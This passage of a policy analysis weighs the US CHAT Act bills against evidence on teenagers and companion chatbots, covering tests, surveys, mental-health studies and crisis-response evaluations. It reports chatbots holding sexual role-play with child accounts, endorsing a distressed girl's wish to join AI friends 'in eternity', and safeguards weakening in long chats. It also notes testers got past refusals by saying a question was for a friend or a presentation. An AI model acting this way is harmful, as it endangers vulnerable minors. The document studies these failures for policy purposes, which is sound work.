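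Tests like these can show that a product will produce sexual content for an account that appears to belong to a child, and even a few failures matter when the company says it prevents this. But the testers chose the characters and knew what they were looking for, so the results don't show how often real minors come across such content. The closest survey figure, from Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, is that about one in three teenage users said a companion had said or done something that made them uncomfortable, which could be anything from a sexual remark to an insult.

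### What the companies changed

In December 2024, Character.AI described limits on suggestive content for teenagers, which Michigan Public (2024) also reported. These limits were in place before either group published, but the 2025 tests suggest they were not enough.

In October 2025, the company went much further and announced a ban on open-ended chats for minors. Robb, a researcher at Common Sense Media, dated the ban itself to November in a presentation. But in late December a spokesperson told The Independent that the company would "soon" block Americans under 18, so it may not have fully implemented the ban by then.

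If this change works, it will prevent sexual conversations with minors more reliably than any filter could, because minors will not be able to chat with the characters at all. But the company has to know which users are minors. When ParentsTogether Action ran its tests, Character.AI did not verify ages, and a child could open an adult account. In January 2026, Kentucky alleged that the company's age checks and filters were still ineffective or easy to bypass, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

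Meta announced at the end of August 2025 that it was retraining its chatbots not to have romantic or sexualized conversations with teenagers, and that it would limit which characters those users could access (The Decoder, *Meta updates its chatbots to block sensitive and romantic conversations with teens*, 2025). In a test released just before the announcement, Common Sense Media's *Meta AI* found that the filtering of sexual content on teenage accounts was already "much better" than before, although it did not always block explicit role-play.

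Senators heard a less favorable account two weeks later. Torney (2025), in *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney*, wrote that the problem of sexual role-play with teenage accounts "has not been fixed," although his organization's own assessment had said it was not "entirely fixed." In his example, a tester posing as a 14-year-old described sexual contact with a teacher, and Meta AI asked follow-up questions without urging her to tell a trusted adult. That is a serious failure, but the chatbot was not taking part in sexual role-play. Torney added that his team had still obtained harmful replies on 12 September, after Meta's announcement. The one he included from that day concerned an eating disorder, so it does not show whether the new limits on sexual content were working.

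OpenAI's parental controls let parents reduce the sensitive content ChatGPT shows a teenager. In October 2025, Common Sense Media (2025) credited the company with "meaningful progress" but found that safeguards weakened in long conversations, especially when a teenager built elaborate scenarios or tried out different personas. Sexual role-play often involves such scenarios or personas, but the group's announcement included no separate result for it.

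These tests were all done in 2025, and those of Character.AI came before its ban. They are good evidence of what the products did then, but not of what a 14-year-old would encounter on them in December 2026. The most direct way to find out would be to repeat the ParentsTogether Action test, starting with an attempt to open an account.

### What the bills would restrict

Both bills most clearly cover explicit text, because they restrict sexually explicit communication with minors. They take their definition of sexually explicit conduct from federal child pornography law, which Congress wrote with images in mind, but apply it to conversations that describe or encourage that conduct. The definition does not include flirting, kissing or declarations of love.

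This rule would have mattered more to A.W. than the first bill's parental consent requirement. His mother had noticed him using the app on a long drive, asked about it, and let him continue because it looked like a children's app for chatting with celebrities. If the company had asked for her consent, she would probably have given it.

If B.R. did pretend to be older, the age check would have been more useful in her case. Version 2.0 would let her give a false age again. Its ban on explicit communication would still protect her, since it covers any user who is actually a minor, but the company could argue that it had reasonably relied on the age she gave. That argument would be weaker if she had told the characters her real age.

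The bills differ most over romance. Under the first, a company could let a chatbot have a romantic relationship with a 13-year-old if a parent had consented and the conversation never became explicit. 2.0's ban on simulated romance would cover much of what ParentsTogether Action counted, as well as the romantic conversations that Meta's rules allowed. It might not cover an isolated remark about a child's attractiveness, because such a remark is neither explicit nor a relationship.

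Whether Meta would have to comply is less certain. Meta AI is a general-purpose chatbot, so it raises the same difficulty as ChatGPT. The separate characters Meta offers as friends or older siblings fit the definition of a companion chatbot much better.

The romance rule is also more open to a legal challenge. The Supreme Court has long allowed legislatures to keep sexual material from minors but has not recognized a similar exception for love stories. A company could argue that the rule would stop a 17-year-old from writing a love story with a chatbot. The sponsors could reply that the rule restricts a simulated relationship with the user, not fiction about other people. That distinction would be hard to draw on an app where users play characters themselves.

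Neither bill deals with the failure in Torney's example. The alerts to parents cover self-harm and suicide, but not a child's account of abuse by an adult. Extending the alerts to abuse would be risky because the abuser may be a parent. It would be safer to require chatbots to direct the child to a hotline or another trusted adult.

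## What research shows about teenagers and companion chatbots

The lawsuits describe what happened to a few children, and the tests show what chatbots will write to adults posing as children. Neither shows how many teenagers use companion chatbots, what they use them for, or whether most of them are better or worse off for using them.

The only statistic in the 2025 release from Sen. Jon Husted's office measures mothers' opinions, so it can't show how many children chatbots have harmed. Jennifer Bransford, founder of Count on Mothers, a group that collects mothers' views on policy, said 97% of U.S. mothers want the federal government to make tech companies prevent and reduce harm to minors. She cited the group's "national research", but the release gives no sample size, question wording or date. As she described it, the figure concerns tech companies in general, not chatbots or the CHAT Act.

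### How many teenagers use them

The best-known estimate of how many teenagers use AI companions comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 conducted in April and May 2025. In it, 72% said they had used an AI companion at least once, 52% used one at least a few times a month, and 13% used one daily.

The survey defined companions broadly. It described them as "like digital friends or characters you can text or talk with" and named Character.AI and Replika, but it also counted ChatGPT and Claude when people used them as companions. Chatting about "your day, interests, or anything on your mind" was enough to count as companion use. A teenager who once told ChatGPT about a bad day could reasonably have answered yes, although ChatGPT probably falls outside both CHAT bills. Education Week (2025) reported that Robb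 himself wondered whether some teenagers had confused companions with programs like ChatGPT, though he thought the true number was still large.

A Pew Research Center survey suggests his doubt was justified. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64% of 1,458 teenagers of the same ages, surveyed in autumn 2025, used AI chatbots for any purpose. Common Sense Media's earlier survey found a larger share using companions, even though companion users should be a subset of chatbot users. Only 16% of Pew's teenagers had used a chatbot for casual conversation, and 12% for emotional support or advice. These questions may miss teenagers who role-play with characters for fun, so the 16% figure does not measure companion use either.

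The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, surveyed about 1,000 high school students. According to Michigan Public's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship* (2025), 42% said that they or someone they knew had used AI for companionship, and 19% said the same of romantic relationships with AI. In a mailing, the center also applied the 42% figure to using AI for mental health support and to escape from real life.

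Including acquaintances can greatly inflate such figures. If one student in 20 used AI for companionship, and each student knew the habits of ten others picked at random, about 43% could truthfully say that they or someone they knew did so. Robb and Mann asked teenagers only about themselves, and 8% reported romantic or flirtatious use.

Surveys about emotional support give more consistent answers:

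- In a RAND study, 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier, according to HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* (2026). Some of these respondents were adults.
- Among 39,761 Ontario students in grades 4 to 12, about 21% had asked a chatbot for help with feelings or relationships, according to the University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress*.
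- In March 2026, 37% of AI users aged 9 to 17 had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). That is about a third of all 1,204 children surveyed.

Much of this probably happens on general-purpose chatbots. When Common Sense Media asked which AI tool children used most, 40% named ChatGPT, and Character.AI does not appear in the published list of answers. The survey took place after Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chats for minors, which may partly explain its absence from the list.

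### What they use them for

In Robb and Mann's survey, the reasons that teenagers who had used companions gave most often were entertainment (30%) and interest in the technology (28%), followed by advice (18%). Of all the teenagers surveyed, 18% used companions to practice conversation, 12% for emotional or mental health support, and 9% as a friend or best friend.

Among teenagers who used AI companions, 80% spent more time with friends than with the companions, and 6% spent less. But a third had at some point chosen a companion over a real person to discuss something important or serious.

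The 2026 survey suggests that unhappy children depend on chatbots more than others do. It asked children whom they would talk to first about their feelings, and 56% chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and only 5% a chatbot. But among those who rated their happiness at 6 out of 10 or lower, 16% chose a chatbot. An average across all users could easily hide what happens to this small group.

In the RAND study, 63% of the young people who sought mental health advice from chatbots had told no one, so their parents may not know. That is an argument for the parental alerts in both bills, though some teenagers may turn to a chatbot because they don't want their parents to know.

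### Distress and chatbot use

Young people who use AI for emotional support tend to be in worse mental health. The JED Foundation, a youth mental health group, surveyed 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 and found that those who used AI for companionship or emotional support were lonelier and had a greater history of suicidal thoughts and behavior (*JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence*). In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than monthly or never. The difference in happiness was smaller, with daily users averaging 7.9 out of 10 and children who never used AI averaging 8.5.

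These surveys can't show that chatbots cause distress. Teenagers may seek out chatbots because they are already lonely. Something else, such as bullying or a divorce, may also make a teenager both unhappy and eager for someone to talk to. JED's measure is especially hard to interpret because a student's suicidal thoughts may have begun before the student ever used a chatbot. Kayla Anderson, who leads JED's research, made the same point about cause in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026).

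Studies that follow the same teenagers over time can show whether distress or chatbot use came first. Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, found very little research of this kind. In one study of Chinese adolescents, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health later. This supports the view that distress comes first, but it is a single study, and it measured dependence on AI in general rather than use of companion chatbots.

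Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary data suggest children with worse mental health seek out AI, which may then make their problems worse. If so, researchers who test only whether distress came before AI use would miss part of the harm.

### Experiments and longer studies of adults

Researchers have run stronger studies on adults. With random assignment, an experiment can measure a chatbot's effects even if lonely people are more likely to choose to use one. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 participants to either chat with Replika or play word games every day for three weeks. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships with other people, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Four weeks after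 the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

This is evidence against a large average effect over three weeks, but it can't rule out a smaller one. A simple comparison of two equal groups with this total size would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. It would also be very unlikely to detect a rare catastrophe.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, with 981 adults over four weeks. The researchers varied whether people used text or voice and whether the conversations were personal, and found no significant effects on loneliness, socializing, emotional dependence or problematic use. Because they compared only different ways of using a chatbot, the result does not show whether using one is better or worse than not using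 one.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* reports a year-long study of more than 2,000 adults. Greater use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, the researchers found evidence only of the reverse, that people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. Because the results depended on the measure used, it is too early to be confident in either direction.

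None of these findings can be applied directly to a 14-year-old. Teenagers are more sensitive to social approval than adults and are still learning how to handle relationships, so the effects on them could be larger. The effects might also be different in kind, for instance if a shy teenager used a chatbot to practice conversations and then had them with other people.

### Reported benefits

Many young people think chatbots help them. In the RAND study, 92% of those who had sought mental health advice from chatbots found it somewhat or very helpful, according to Powers Health's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* (2026). In a survey of adolescents by Myers and colleagues, 65% believed AI had helped them or a friend, while 9% reported harmful experiences. Robb and Mann found that 39% of companion users had applied social skills in real life after practicing them with a companion,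 but fewer than one in ten said they used one to feel less lonely.

These answers deserve some weight, since teenagers know whether a conversation made them feel better. But a chatbot that flatters its users will also get good ratings, as the RAND researchers warned. In research by Surgo Health and its partners, young people often felt better right after using AI, but the relief did not consistently lead to good experiences over time. Results were worse when AI replaced care instead of adding to it.

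The American Psychological Association (APA) advises against using AI as a replacement for therapy, according to the news report *Using AI for advice or other personal reasons linked to depression*. The APA also calls AI literacy an "imperative" skill for young people, including the ability to recognize misinformation and unhealthy emotional attachments. The advice about therapy is sensible for teenagers who can see a therapist, but many can't. AJMC (2026) reported that four in ten teenagers with a major depressive episode in the past year received no mental health services. For them, the alternative to a chatbot may be no help at all, and nobody has shown which is better.

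### How chatbots respond to a teenager in crisis

The evidence about what chatbots write to a teenager in danger is firmer. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues reviewed tests of these replies in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (2026). They work at Crisis Text Line, which provides human support by text, so they have a professional interest in the subject, but they acknowledge that there is too little evidence to show that human text services reduce suicidal thoughts.

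The review found that chatbots had become much better at responding to a direct statement of suicidal intent. They still responded poorly to hints, especially when a teenager spread them across several messages. In a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, researchers posed as a 13-year-old who was struggling with self-harm, and 44% of the chatbot's responses were harmful. When it refused, the researchers often got an answer by claiming the question was for a friend or a presentation.

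Companion chatbots did worse than general-purpose ones in adolescent crisis scenarios and referred users to help less often. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) presented ten therapy and companion bots with three fictional teenagers in distress. In one scenario, a girl wanted to join her AI friends "in eternity," and three of the ten bots supported the idea. Those bots may have failed to detect that she was talking about suicide, but a responsible adult would at least have asked what she meant.

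Ten bots and three invented teenagers are too few to give a reliable failure rate. Most studies in the review were also artificial because researchers sent one scripted message and graded one reply, while a real conversation can last for months. In one of the few tests with several turns, unsafe content increased as the conversation went on.

Zuromski and colleagues found no research that followed young people over time to see how chatbot conversations affected their suicide risk. They also questioned whether referrals to crisis lines work. In interviews with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis, none reported calling a crisis line the chatbot had suggested, and some found the suggestion distressing. Both CHAT bills require referrals, which are worth having but may accomplish little unless a person follows up.

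### How many suicides to expect among users

Suppose, in round numbers, that the United States has 20 million people aged 13 to 17 and that 7 in every 100,000 of them die by suicide each year. If 52% regularly use AI companions, as Robb and Mann found, there are 10.4 million regular users. If chatbots had no effect on suicide, and these users were otherwise like other teenagers, the expected number of deaths among them would be:

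10,400,000 × 7 ÷ 100,000 = 728 a year.

Pew's figure of 12% who had sought emotional support or advice from chatbots gives 168. Even if chatbots had no effect, the actual number would probably be higher than either estimate, because teenagers who are already distressed are more likely to turn to chatbots.

Some teenagers with long chat histories would die by suicide even if every chatbot were harmless, so a list of such deaths, however long, can't establish that chatbots raise the suicide rate. Researchers would have to find a higher suicide rate among users than among otherwise similar teenagers who did not use chatbots. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a 2026 review, similarly concludes that researchers have documented harms such as dependency in some groups but have not measured a causal effect across the population.

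The absence of a visible rise would not rule out harm either. If regular use raised the risk of suicide by 10%, about 73 more teenagers would die each year. Those deaths would be about 5% of all suicides in this age group, an increase that is easy to mistake for ordinary variation from year to year.

The calculation also does not rule out that a chatbot contributed to a particular death. A chatbot could contribute to one teenager's death and help prevent another's, leaving the total unchanged. Determining whether ChatGPT contributed to Adam Raine's death requires evidence about his case.

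Suicidal thoughts are far more common than suicides. AJMC reported that about one in five high school students told the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2023 that they had considered attempting suicide. At that rate, about 2 million of the 10.4 million regular users would have considered it. Any chatbot popular with teenagers will talk to some who are suicidal, whatever the cause, so its maker has to prepare for those conversations.

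### Acting before the evidence is complete

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, urges lawmakers not to "react to moral panic." In ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), Alex Ambrose compares current fears with earlier ones about television and video games. Ambrose opposes bans, age checks for every user and time limits set by law, and favors parental controls, protocols for suicidal conversations, and an optional setting that lets parents mark a device as a child's. Ambrose criticizes the first CHAT Act for covering general-purpose chatbots, though its "primary purpose" test suggests narrower coverage, and praises version 2.0 for its tiers and for letting users state their own age.

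Ambrose is right that restrictions have drawbacks. Age checks can expose private information, and a ban would remove whatever help teenagers now get from chatbots. But Ambrose relies on the lack of research showing that chatbots harm health as severely as tobacco does, when scientists have barely begun to study teenagers and chatbots and had decades to study smoking. Ambrose also calls the benefits of round-the-clock support "crucial," though the evidence for them is no better than the evidence for harm.

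Robb and Mann, by contrast, recommend that nobody under 18 use AI companions until companies verify ages properly and redesign their products. They argue that with so many users, harm to even a small percentage would affect many teenagers. Thao Ha, a psychologist at Arizona State University, told ASU News (*AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows*, 2026) that the technology was moving faster than scientists or governance could. By the time a five-year study ended, teenagers would probably be using different products.

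The case for acting early is strongest for crisis protocols, which both sides support. Stopping a chatbot from encouraging suicide would do teenagers almost no harm, even if chatbots turned out to be good for them on average. Keeping all minors off these products would do more harm in that case, so it needs better evidence.

The federal study proposed in section 8 of the CHAT Act 2.0 would supply some of the missing research on self-harm, dependency and exploitation. But the section lists only adverse outcomes to study, so the study could count harms without showing whether teenagers were worse off overall. It could also miss much of the emotional support teenagers seek from ChatGPT. The section sets no deadline for the study, while the bill's rules would take effect 180 days after enactment.
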